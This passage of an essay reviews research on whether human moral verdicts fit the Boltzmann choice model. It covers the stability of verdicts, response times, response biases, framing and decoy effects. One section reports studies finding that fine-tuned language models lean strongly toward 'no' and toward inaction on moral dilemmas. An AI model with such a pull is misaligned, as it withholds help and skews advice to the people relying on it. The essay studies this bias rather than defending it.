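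Boerstler and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the wavering isn't error. A person who is indifferent between two patients can choose one today and the other tomorrow while following the same policy. The formula allows for this, since neither answer is a mistake when the gap is zero. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients do care who gets the kidney. They also describe a practical difficulty in learning a person's values. Answers to close cases are the most informative about where the person draws the line, but they are also the most likely to change.

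### Measuring the gap from the answers

Calling a pair "hard" because people disagree about it is crude, so Boerstler and colleagues estimated how close each pair was for each participant. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the two-option Boltzmann formula, to each person's answers, which gave a weight for each feature and so a score for each patient. Among the hard pairs, people's answers were more stable when their fitted scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly).

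The finding that people are inconsistent on pairs with similar scores is partly circular. The fitting procedure has no measure of how difficult a person finds a choice, so it infers the gap between scores from the answers, assuming that inconsistent answers mean a small gap. If someone picks patient A ten times and patient B ten times, the fit moves the two patients' scores closer together. The circularity is only partial because the repeated pairs made up about a fifth of the answers, and the same few weights had to account for all the rest.

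Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, removed much of the circularity by fitting each person's weights to the non-repeated pairs and using those weights to predict stability on the repeated pairs. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. The patients had eight features this time, and the six repeated pairs varied in how much people had to trade features off against each other. In the easiest two pairs, one patient was ahead on seven features and the other on one, while in the hardest two, each was ahead on four.

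On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two lopsided pairs and less consistent as the fitted scores came closer together. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because a person's wavering on a repeated pair did not affect that pair's score.

One source of circularity remains. Because the fitted weights absorb β, someone who answers erratically gets small weights on every feature, so all of that person's pairs look close. Keswani and colleagues' regression gives each participant their own baseline, which should remove part of this effect. Boerstler and colleagues instead rescaled every participant's weights to the same overall length, which avoids this second kind of circularity but not the first.

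Boerstler and colleagues fitted a straight line to stability that starts at 86 percent when the two rescaled scores are equal and rises by about 2 percentage points for each extra unit of gap between them. Under the formula, people should choose at random when the gap is zero, which would give a stability of about 59 percent. Some of the mismatch comes from fitting a straight line to a relationship that should curve. But the fitted scores are also estimates, and they leave out anything a participant cared about that wasn't a weighted sum of the listed features, so a pair that is tied in the model may not be a tie to the person.

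Keswani and colleagues also found that, for the same fitted gap, people who spread their attention over more features were less stable. Taken at face value, this contradicts the Boltzmann model, in which only the gap matters. However, random answers also make a fitted model spread its weights over many features, since they contain no real pattern, so the spread might be a result of the instability rather than its cause.

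### Measuring value separately

The cleanest way to avoid this circularity is to measure value without using choices. Cohen and Quinlan do this in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, using Psychological Value Theory, which Cohen and others had developed earlier. In this theory, people perceive the value of a person or thing, and their impression of it fluctuates, as impressions of handwriting do in Thurstone's account.

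Cohen's group measured value by magnitude estimation, a technique also used to study perceptions such as brightness. They told participants that a chimpanzee had a personal value of 1,000 and asked them to value other things on the same scale, so that something valued twice as much would get 2,000. Each participant estimated each item once, and the researchers took the distribution of estimates across participants to represent the fluctuations within any one person's perception. Thurstone pooled his students' judgments in the same way. Pooling risks mistaking disagreement between people for uncertainty within each person.

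For any two items, the group then calculated how much the distributions overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The distributions for a thief and an astronaut might overlap less than those for a judge and a police officer. Overlap depends on both the distance between the typical values and the spread around them. The theory therefore predicts fewer errors when the distance is large relative to the spread, much as Thurstone's full formula does. In the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, the error rate depends only on the distance.

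In Cohen and Quinlan's first experiment, a separate group of 82 students read that one person was about to be killed, and that they could save this person only if another was killed instead. The two people were drawn at random from 23 types, including a nun, an orphan, a soldier and a thief. As the distributions of the two people's measured values overlapped more, students became less likely to save the person with the higher value and took longer to answer. A simple curve based on overlap accounted for 97 percent of the variation in choices, and a straight line accounted for 88 percent of the variation in response times.

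Cohen and Quinlan also fitted a model of the decision process. It repeatedly draws a random value from each person's distribution, steps towards the higher one, and stops when it reaches a boundary representing one of the answers. When the distributions overlap a lot, more steps go the wrong way, so the model takes longer to reach a boundary and more often reaches the wrong one. With a parameter for a general reluctance to act, it accounted for 89 percent of the variation in choices and response times together, and for 83 and 88 percent in two further experiments. In the group's earlier experiments, the measured values predicted answers much better than the number of lives at stake did.

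The measurements also carry over between countries. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* used values from American students to predict the answers of students in Britain and China. The model accounted for 88 and 91 percent of the variation in two British experiments and 93 percent in the Chinese one, though for the Chinese result it had to include a strong bias towards inaction.

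This is the best evidence that the error assumption holds for something people perceive. The values came from a different task and different people, so a person's inconsistency could not have made the gap look small. But the percentages are less impressive than they appear, because Cohen and Quinlan rounded overlap to the nearest tenth and compared averages over many answers, which left the model a small number of smooth points to match. Such averages can follow a smooth curve even when individual answers are very hard to predict.

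The procedure also discards some of the people who fit the theory least. Cohen and Quinlan removed participants who saved the more valued person no more often than chance, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. But the person about to die was the more valued one in about half the dilemmas, so someone who always refused to have one person killed to save another would have scored about 50 percent, the same as someone answering at random. The rule removed only three people in the first experiment and two in the second, too few to affect the averages much, but because of it the theory's success does not extend to judges with absolute principles.

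The students were asked "Would you save…?", which is a question about what they would do, not whether it would be right. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* compared the two questions by giving 240 people 24 dilemmas and asking some whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would do it. The decision-maker's closeness to the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. People evidently weigh different things in the two cases, so a curve fitted to choices may have a different shape from one fitted to verdicts.

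### Response times as a second witness

Research on response times gives another way to check fitted gaps, because the procedure that estimates the gaps uses only the answers. Jonathan Baron and colleagues borrowed the Rasch model, which test designers use to separate how able a student is from how difficult a question is. Each person has a general tendency to endorse sacrificing one life to save several, and each dilemma has a difficulty, meaning how strongly it discourages that answer:

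P(endorses the sacrifice) = σ(tendency − difficulty)

Under the threshold formula for binary verdicts with β fixed at 1, a person whose tendency exceeds the dilemma's difficulty by 2 will endorse the sacrifice 88 percent of the time.

*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* applied the model to five existing data sets and found that people took longest when tendency and difficulty matched. Baron and Gürçay (2017), in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests*, extended the analysis to 26 data sets and found that people were slower when they gave the answer that the model made less likely for them. In the example above, the 12 percent of answers that reject the sacrifice would tend to be slower. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were slower when they departed from their usual choice of patient.

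The agreement across so many data sets makes it hard to dismiss the fitted gap as an artefact of the fitting, but the gap doesn't measure error. A person who gives a slow, unexpected answer could be making a mistake they would regret, or could have noticed a consideration that the usual answer leaves out. Researchers cannot tell which from response times.

### Firm answers that reverse

Results are less reassuring when the interval between questions is longer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1, "Definitely should do it", to 7, "Definitely should not do it", with 4 for neither. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed.

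The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. The rating changed in 49 percent of cases, by about two points on average. In 14 percent of cases it crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict on whether the agent should act. If each answer were an independent draw that matched the person's usual verdict with probability p, the chance of a reversal would be 2 × p × (1 − p). A reversal rate of 14 percent then gives a p of about 0.92 and a βΔ of about 2.5, which falls between the values for the hard and easy kidney pairs.

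So the formula can account for the number of reversals, but their size is harder to explain. If people reverse only because their view lies close to the line, most reversals should be small, such as a move from 3 to 5. But the average was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. The Transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals, at 8 percent, as we would expect if it was the clearest case. But the people who did reverse on it moved 4.55 points on average. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who starts at 7 has to move four points to cross the middle. Still, these people had gone from a firm answer to one clearly on the other side.

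The Boltzmann model can fit such jumps if a single impression is noisy enough to land almost anywhere on the scale. Then a rating of 7 is weak evidence that the person sees a large gap, and a learner that treats strong words as a sign of a settled view will be overconfident. Alternatively, a few answers may come from something unrelated to the gap, such as misreading or inattention, and would then occur at the same rate in clear cases as in close ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because they did not separately measure how large each person thought the gap was.

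The dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another, but this does not seem to explain why the verdicts were unreliable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlation with those reported for other measures of moral judgment, such as interviews about moral reasoning and a questionnaire on general moral principles. The other correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the one for the dilemmas was not unusual.

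### Changes of mind

A reversal is an error only if the person's view stayed the same. If a participant discussed the dilemma and came to a better conclusion, the second answer is a correction, and a model with a fixed V wrongly treats it as noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round to look for signs of this, and 241 gave usable answers. Only 16 percent reported changing their minds about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Scores on a test of willingness to revise one's beliefs did not predict who changed.

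The changes also tended not to last. People who changed a rating between the first and second rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again between the second and third. A single stray answer in the second round could produce both changes, so this is roughly the pattern passing noise would produce. Ratings did become somewhat more stable. The correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.74, and the share of ratings that changed fell to 43 percent, although the people who returned for the third round may have been more careful than those who didn't.

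Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided, as well as in their individual answers. They fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed across all possible pairs of patients. With the flexible version of their model, agreement was about 80 percent for two sessions of the same person and about 74 percent for two different people, a surprisingly small difference. As a control, they applied a fixed list of rules to the same pairs. Agreement was 88 percent rather than 100 because one session's answers are not enough to recover the rules exactly.

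The study took the difference between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. It may be, but the control was a judge who never errs. A judge with fixed values and a moderate β would also give slightly different answers in each session, so models fitted to those answers would disagree more than models fitted to the rules. A better control would have been a simulated judge with constant weights and as much noise as the participant.

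Keswani and colleagues provide a sharper test, since constant noise should reduce agreement equally whether two sessions are two days apart or eight. Agreement between a person's session models declined as the interval grew. The correlation was small (−0.12), but with so many pairs of sessions it was very unlikely to be due to chance. People's values therefore seem to drift somewhat, in addition to the noise.

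The drift differed between participants. Keswani and colleagues classified 147 people as stable in both their answers and the models trained on those answers, and 153 as unstable in both. The stable group relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while the unstable group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less well as the gap between sessions grew.

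If a judge's standard drifts, repeating the questions cannot rescue the assumption that inconsistent verdicts are errors. A judge might always favour the patient with the most life to gain in the first week, and the patient who has waited longest in the second. Each week's verdicts are error-free by that week's standard. But if a learner pools them, the judge appears to choose at random on every pair where the two standards conflict, including pairs the judge never found difficult. The learner will then infer a tiny moral difference even where the difference was large under each standard.

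People's choices cannot settle whether to treat the later standard as better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the stable group's growing reliance on one feature could mean that people were forming a clearer view or that they were tired and taking a shortcut. A learner should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The researchers suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

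### Steady and wrong

So far, an error has meant a departure from what the same person usually says, or from values that people assign on a scale. Anyone who takes V to be the moral truth needs the stronger claim that verdicts are most accurate where the real moral gap is largest. None of these experiments tests that claim, because none had the correct moral answers to compare the verdicts with.

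Stability does put limits on accuracy. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, incompatible verdicts about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, so a judge who often reverses can't be highly reliable. The converse fails. For a choice between two options, a judge who gives the same answer 99 percent of the time is right either 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time, depending on whether the usual answer is the right one. If s is a judge's stability across many cases of one kind, and q is the share of those cases in which the usual answer is right, then

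accuracy = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

Suppose that on difficult cases people give their usual answer 86 percent of the time, and that answer is right in 90 percent of cases. Their accuracy is then about 79 percent. If on easy-seeming cases they give their usual answer 99 percent of the time, but it is right in only 70 percent of cases, their accuracy is about 70 percent. Their verdicts are more stable on the easy-seeming cases but less accurate. The experiments measure stability (s), but we can't infer from them how often the usual answer is right (q).

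The perceived gap may differ from the real one especially when many lives are at stake. Slovic writes in *Valuing life* (2024) that people value an individual life highly when it is the only one at risk, but value the same life less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. If the perceived badness of deaths grew with the logarithm of their number, the perceived gap between one death and ten would equal the gap between 100,000 deaths and a million. With β at 1, the formula would then predict that people misjudge which is worse 9 percent of the time in both cases, although the real difference is nine lives in the first and 900,000 in the second. Similarly, in the comparison of judgments and choices, changing how many people would benefit affected neither participants' verdicts nor what they said they would do.

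For centuries, many people consistently approved of slavery. If there are moral facts, the difference between enslaving people and leaving them free must be among the largest there are, so the Boltzmann-rational model predicts the fewest mistakes in such cases. Slaveholders profited from their verdicts, and errors may still become rarer as the moral difference grows among judges with nothing to gain. But the model has no term for what a judge stands to gain, and many people who owned no slaves also approved of slavery.

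A better reply is that we remember these errors because they are so striking. Most people in most societies have condemned the unprovoked killing of a neighbour, but correct verdicts like this attract little notice. Mistakes could therefore still be rarer at large gaps than at small ones. But the Boltzmann model also requires the probability of error to shrink towards zero as the gap grows. With β at 2 and a gap of 3, the chance of a mistaken verdict is about one in four hundred. If a learner starts with even odds on whether slavery is 3 units better or 3 units worse than freedom, a single slaveholder's verdict for slavery will multiply the odds in its favour by about four hundred.

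## Whether errors are equally likely in both directions

If there are moral facts, slaveholders' verdicts on slavery erred in the direction that suited slaveholders. The Boltzmann formula cannot represent errors that lean one way, because the logistic function is symmetrical: σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

### A constant pull

The simplest way to represent a lean is to add a response bias b, a constant pull toward one answer whatever the case:

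P(acceptable) = σ(β × (V(a) − τ) + b)

A positive b makes "acceptable" more likely, and a negative b makes "wrong" more likely. The table gives the chance that a judge with β = 2 calls an act acceptable, with and without a bias.

| Act's value | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 above the threshold | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 1 above | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| At the threshold | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 below | 0.12 | 0.05 |
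| 3 below | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The biased judge condemns 27 percent of acts one unit above the threshold but excuses only 5 percent of acts one unit below it. The bias makes almost no difference in clear cases, so researchers have to look for it in close ones.

Unfortunately, the last column also describes a judge with no bias and a higher threshold. Rearranging the formula gives

P(acceptable) = σ(β × (V(a) − (τ − b/β)))

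so a b of −1 has exactly the same effect here as raising τ by 0.5. From binary verdicts, a learner can estimate the combination τ − b/β, but no amount of data will split it into its parts. A learner that is free to choose the threshold can always move it to a point around which the errors look symmetrical. The symmetry assumption can fail a test only if something other than the verdicts fixes the threshold.

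Asking the opposite question can reveal a bias toward answering "yes" or "no". Suppose a judge answers yes to "Is this acceptable?" 40 percent of the time and yes to "Is this wrong?" 30 percent of the time. The first result suggests that the judge accepts the act 40 percent of the time, and the second suggests 70 percent. A bias toward "no" lowers the log-odds of "yes" for both questions, whereas the judge's view of the act raises one and lowers the other. The log-odds of "yes" are −0.41 and −0.85. Half the difference between them, 0.22, reflects the judge's view and corresponds to accepting the act 55 percent of the time. Half their sum, −0.63, is the bias toward "no".

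This method does not detect a bias toward condemning, because a judge with that bias answers "no" to one question and "yes" to the other, just as a strict judge would.

### Discernment and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion is how much evidence they want before giving a particular answer. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

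d′ = z(share of wrong acts condemned) − z(share of acceptable acts condemned)

Suppose one judge condemns 84 percent of wrong acts and 16 percent of acceptable ones, while a harsher judge condemns 98 percent and 50 percent. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish wrong acts from acceptable ones about equally well. If half the acts are wrong, the first judge is right 84 percent of the time and the harsher one 74 percent. A model that assumes errors are symmetric around the true threshold would count the harsher judge's extra errors as noise, and its estimate of β for that judge would be more than a third too low.

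The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Cohen and Quinlan give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, where a low criterion wastes resources on harmless lumps and a high one misses cancers. A court that convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt deliberately accepts more mistaken acquittals to reduce mistaken convictions.

Bialek and Terbeck (2016), in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, propose applying this theory to moral dilemmas. In their pilot study, only one of almost 200 people would kill a patient and use the organs to save five others, but more than 60 percent would divert a runaway trolley or poisonous fumes towards a single victim. Bialek and Terbeck suggest that people compare the consequences in much the same way in each dilemma, but that alarm at directly causing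 harm shifts the criterion.

This is only a proposal, and it is hard to test. In a hearing experiment, the researcher knows whether there was a tone, but nobody has a set of correct moral verdicts to check answers against. If the criterion can also shift from one dilemma to the next, it can explain any pattern of answers.

### The pull toward doing nothing

Cohen and Quinlan measured how much people value a nun or a thief separately from the dilemmas, which partly substitutes for knowing the correct answers. They wanted to explain why people will pull a lever to divert a trolley onto one person but won't push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Their own dilemmas varied who had to do the killing (the participant or an anonymous other) and whether the method was strangling or unspecified.

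Someone who always tried to save the more valued person would have acted in about half the dilemmas, but the students acted in only 38 percent. At the same degree of overlap between the measured values, they made more mistakes when saving the more valued person required acting than when it required doing nothing. This directly violates symmetry, if the measured values are the right standard.

A model using the values alone accounted for 52 percent of the variation in choices and response times. Adding a bias toward inaction raised this to 87 percent, and also assuming that people answered on less evidence when they had to kill someone themselves raised it to 89 percent. Cohen and Quinlan considered two ways the bias might work. Inaction could have an advantage from the start, or it could gain a little with every piece of evidence. The data favoured the second. The shift toward inaction was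 0.46 standard deviations in all the dilemmas, plus another 0.14 when the participant had to do the killing. Strangling made no reliable difference.

In the second experiment, the person who needed saving would otherwise be tortured to death over several days. Students acted 44 percent of the time, and the general shift fell to 0.16. In the third, a humane lethal injection also replaced strangling in some dilemmas. Students acted 48 percent of the time, and the bias almost vanished in the injection cases. Cohen and Quinlan conclude that the bias is a criterion that people adjust according to how bad each mistake would be.

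They acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a shift in the criterion from a shift in value, because adding a constant to the value of everyone who is currently safe would produce the same data. They prefer to explain the data by the criterion because in other experiments it responds to consequences while perception does not. But torture also changes what is at stake. The measured values were for a thief or a nun, not for sparing a thief three days of torture, and even an unbiased person would be more willing to prevent a worse death. These data therefore clearly show a pull toward inaction, but they don't establish that it is a response bias.

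### Norms, consequences and inaction

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate a preference for inaction from respect for moral rules. In the usual dilemma, a person who refuses to kill one to save five might be following a rule against killing or might dislike intervening. The model therefore uses four versions of each dilemma, in which a moral norm forbids or requires the action and the action does more good than harm or more harm than good. For example, a surgeon can kill a patient for organs in one version and stop a colleague from doing so in another.

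The model has three parameters, each a probability. The answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the answer is inaction with probability I, so an I of 0.5 means no preference between acting and not acting.

| Norm | Benefits of acting | I = 0.5 | I = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Greater than costs | 0.48 | 0.42 |
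| Forbids acting | Smaller than costs | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Requires acting | Greater than costs | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Requires acting | Smaller than costs | 0.52 | 0.46 |

In the Boltzmann model with a bias term, the bias matters less as the value gap grows, whereas in the CNI model, the size of the benefits matters only for whether they exceed the costs.

The evidence for I comes from answers that go against both the norm and the consequences, which Baron and Goodwin (2020) call perverse in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. In one of the original studies, people accepted the action in 29 percent of cases where norm and consequences both opposed it, and rejected it in 32 percent of cases where both favoured it. In the model, these figures imply an I of 32/(29 + 32), or about 0.52, which is close to the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

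Baron and Goodwin suspect that many perverse answers come from people who disagree with the experimenters about the dilemma. In one scenario, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless they receive a ransom, which they will spend on weapons. The designers assumed a norm in favour of paying, but many people think there is a norm against it. Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people five scenarios, two of them from the original studies, in all four versions, and asked which option had the better outcome and which a moral rule favoured. In the ransom scenario, 32 percent refused to act when the designers thought both the outcome and the moral rule favoured action. When the answers were scored by the participants' own views, the figure fell to 4 percent. In a scenario about a contagious student, it fell from 40 percent to 9.

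Across the five scenarios, the remaining perverse answers did not lean toward inaction: about 28 favored acting and 17 favored not acting, out of 500 opportunities each. The counts are small, and participants may have adjusted their views of the norm to fit the answers they had just given, which Baron and Goodwin call belief overkill. Still, much of the bias estimated with the model may have been disagreement about the norm.

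Baron and Goodwin's more basic objection is that a preference for inaction can be part of a moral view rather than a rival explanation of someone's choices. Deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules as well as by their consequences, includes the principle "first, do no harm", and a person who applies it consistently will often choose inaction. Experimenters also cannot swap action and inaction while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing is stronger than any norm requiring people to stop a killer, and overruling a colleague has effects of its own, such as undermining their authority.

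Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, defend the model but concede much of this. They agree that a general preference for inaction can be deontological, and that the I parameter may reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a response bias unrelated to morality. They say that the parameters describe patterns of answers and involve no assumptions about mental processes. On their account, the model captures the greater strength of the norm against killing as a difference between N and I.

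This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description. But it means nobody can read I as an error rate. A learner that subtracted I from people's verdicts as noise might discard one of their moral principles.

### The same case in different words

Changing the wording of a question is a cleaner test, because two descriptions of the same act should get the same verdict. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that described the same choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different groups saw the two versions, their average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the difference to 0.22. On a logistic curve, the corrected difference is a shift of about 0.4 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 60–40. The uncorrected difference would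 turn it into 71–29.

When two groups see different wordings of a question, a difference in their approval rates shows that the wording matters but not how many people it affects. If 50 percent approve under one wording and 60 percent under the other, the second wording may lead 10 percent of people to switch to approval, or 30 percent to switch to approval and 20 percent to switch away from it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier studies of moral framing had all compared different groups. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

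The formula could account for a bias that was the same in every case by adding one number. If wording affects only certain cases, or affects people in opposite directions, a learner needs a separate number for each combination of wording, case and person. Asking one person about both wordings of a case has a drawback, since someone who notices the repetition may give the same answer just to be consistent.

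Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that, for the types of scenario they tested, even high levels of academic expertise did not reduce the effects of wording or of the order in which people read the cases. So a person can know a great deal about moral philosophy and still have a substantial response bias.

### People and language models on the same dilemmas

Language models now make moral judgments too, and some are much more biased towards one verdict than people are. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models from 2024 (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). The dilemmas included whether to allow an assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often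 than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

The contrast was sharpest in the problems about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The language models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. A researcher who asked only whether they would stay in the job would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

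In a second study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places but the act stayed the same. The models tended to say "no" either way. The same happened in a third study, which used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum. The average difference between the two wordings in that study was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. In an otherwise evenly balanced case, a difference of 33.7 points corresponds to a pull of about 0.7 toward "no", and 4.6 points to about 0.1.

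The bias probably comes from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning for chatbots usually includes learning from human preferences with the two-option Boltzmann formula. The comparison doesn't isolate that step, so it isn't evidence that the formula caused the bias.

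Newer models are also biased, though not always in the same direction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of questions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one question, a friend is waiting for permission to put an injured deer out of its misery, and in the other, the friend will do so unless someone intervenes. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other. Across eight models, the share of pairs answered this way ranged from 6 to 55 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both questions in 23 percent of pairs, so it was biased toward acting.

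Lee and colleagues selected their pairs by asking a language model to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral thinker, and keeping the cases where the answers conflicted. The eight models answered "no" to both questions about 30 percent of the time on average in these cases, and about 12 percent of the time in the cases that the procedure rejected. This fits the Boltzmann formula with a constant bias, in which the bias changes few answers when one option is clearly better. But "no" also means doing nothing in both questions, so the test can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no".

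*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates more of these pulls by independently varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels. All 23 configurations, covering ten models from three companies, had at least one pull distinguishable from zero. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no", 0.21 toward whichever answer came last, and hardly any toward rejecting the proposal itself.

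GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, showed the opposite pattern. Reversing the question barely changed its answers, so it would have passed the usual test. But with neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, which endorses whatever the question proposes.

When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify the answers, the results agreed closely with separate numerical ratings. Free-text answers therefore look like a good way to avoid biases toward particular words or option positions. They would not remove a preference for inaction, which can shape the decision itself.

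### When a lean is not an error

Whether any of these influences is an error depends on what V represents. If V is the judge's own settled view, a person who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it is not biased when they refuse to kill one to save two, because the difference between killing and letting die belongs in the value of the act. If V is the moral truth and the truth is utilitarian, the same refusal is a systematic error.

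Baron and Goodwin come close to this second position without claiming that the people concerned are confused. They cite an experiment in which many participants opposed a vaccine whose side effects would cause half as many deaths as the disease it prevented. They study such judgments partly to learn why outcomes are sometimes worse than they could be, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a harmful judgment comes from a principle or a habit.

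A learner trying to represent a person's values needs to separate the person's moral principles from their biases, and the two make different predictions. A principle against doing harm should affect cases in which someone does harm. It gives no reason to prefer the word "no", the last answer on a list, or inaction when acting would hurt nobody.

People's answers to the cooperation problems fit the principle fairly well, since they helped about as often whether helping required action or inaction. The models' answers don't fit it, because they favored inaction even on the question of keeping a job. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model giving medical advice might recommend going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient.

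There is also evidence that people think acting and not acting differ in more than physical movement. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* replicated a classic experiment on omission bias and found that participants thought people who caused harm by acting had intended it more, and had done more to bring it about, than people who let it happen. These differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.58 standard deviations. Intention and causation matter in most accounts of wrongdoing, so part of the lean may reflect what people believe about the case. Those beliefs could still be mistaken if the scenario specifies the same intention in both versions.

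### How a pull becomes a moral value

Suppose a judge rates vaccinating children 0.5 units better than not vaccinating them, because the vaccine's rare side effects kill fewer children than the disease does. The judge has a β of 2 and a pull of 1.5 toward doing nothing. When asked whether to start a vaccination programme, the judge says yes with probability σ(2 × 0.5 − 1.5), or about 38 percent.

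A learner that knows β but assumes symmetrical errors concludes that vaccinating is worse by 0.25. More data makes it more confident in this mistake. A hundred verdicts with 38 in favour multiply the odds it gives to a gap of −0.25, against the judge's real view, by about 500 billion.

Now suppose the programme will go ahead unless the judge cancels it. The judge recommends cancelling with probability σ(−2 × 0.5 − 1.5), or 8 percent, and from this the learner infers that vaccinating is better by 1.25. The two estimates average to the correct value, 0.5. Half the difference between them, 0.75, times β gives the pull of 1.5. Asking both ways therefore recovers the judge's view of vaccination, provided the pull is the same each time.

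If the learner has no term for bias, it can still fit both sets of answers by giving intervention itself a value of −0.75. That would be accurate for a judge who believes that whoever intervenes is responsible for the deaths that follow, but not for a judge who merely hesitates to act. The two judges would give identical answers about vaccination, but they would differ on an act that is also worth 0.5 and harms nobody, such as warning a stranger about ice on a path. The first judge would recommend the warning 73 percent of the time, and the hesitant judge 38 percent of the time.

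The error grows when a system acts on the learned values, because such systems usually lack the judge's noise and always pick the option with the highest value. A system that learned from the hesitant judge would value the warning at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and would never warn the stranger.

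## Whether errors are independent

The Boltzmann model assumes that once the values are fixed, a mistake in one verdict gives no information about mistakes in others. It therefore can't represent a bias that many judges share. If a thousand judges all hesitate to act, a learner that asks them about warning a stranger of ice will collect the same mistake hundreds of times. The model also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option to a choice doesn't change the odds between the first two. Either assumption can fail without the other. A judge whose odds do change when an option is added may still make mistakes unrelated to anyone else's, and ten judges who ignore irrelevant options may all have copied the same person.

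### A third option

The independence of irrelevant alternatives follows directly from the formula. The probabilities of A and B are their weights divided by the total weight of everything on the menu. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the total:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

A third option affects only the total, so it can take choices away from A and B but must take them in proportion.

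Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested this with rescue plans for a town hit by a hurricane. Plan A has a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30 percent chance of saving 33. Both save about ten people on average. One menu adds a plan with a 40 percent chance of saving 22, which is plainly worse than A. The other adds a plan with a 25 percent chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B. Psychologists call such an option a decoy, and the tendency to favour whichever option beats it the attraction effect.

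Each participant saw both menus. If the odds between A and B are the same on both, anyone who switches between them is equally likely to switch in either direction. Suppose a participant picks A or B on both menus, with a 2/3 chance of picking A each time. The chance of picking A and then B is 2/3 × 1/3, and the chance of picking B and then A is 1/3 × 2/3. These are equal whatever the odds, so noise alone cannot make switches more likely in one direction.

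In the first ethical experiment, 51 students each answered ten such pairs of menus. When the decoy was worse than one option in a single respect, 84 percent of switches went towards that option. When it was worse in both respects, 76 percent did. For a control decoy that was worse than both options, the figure was 33 percent, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from 50 percent.

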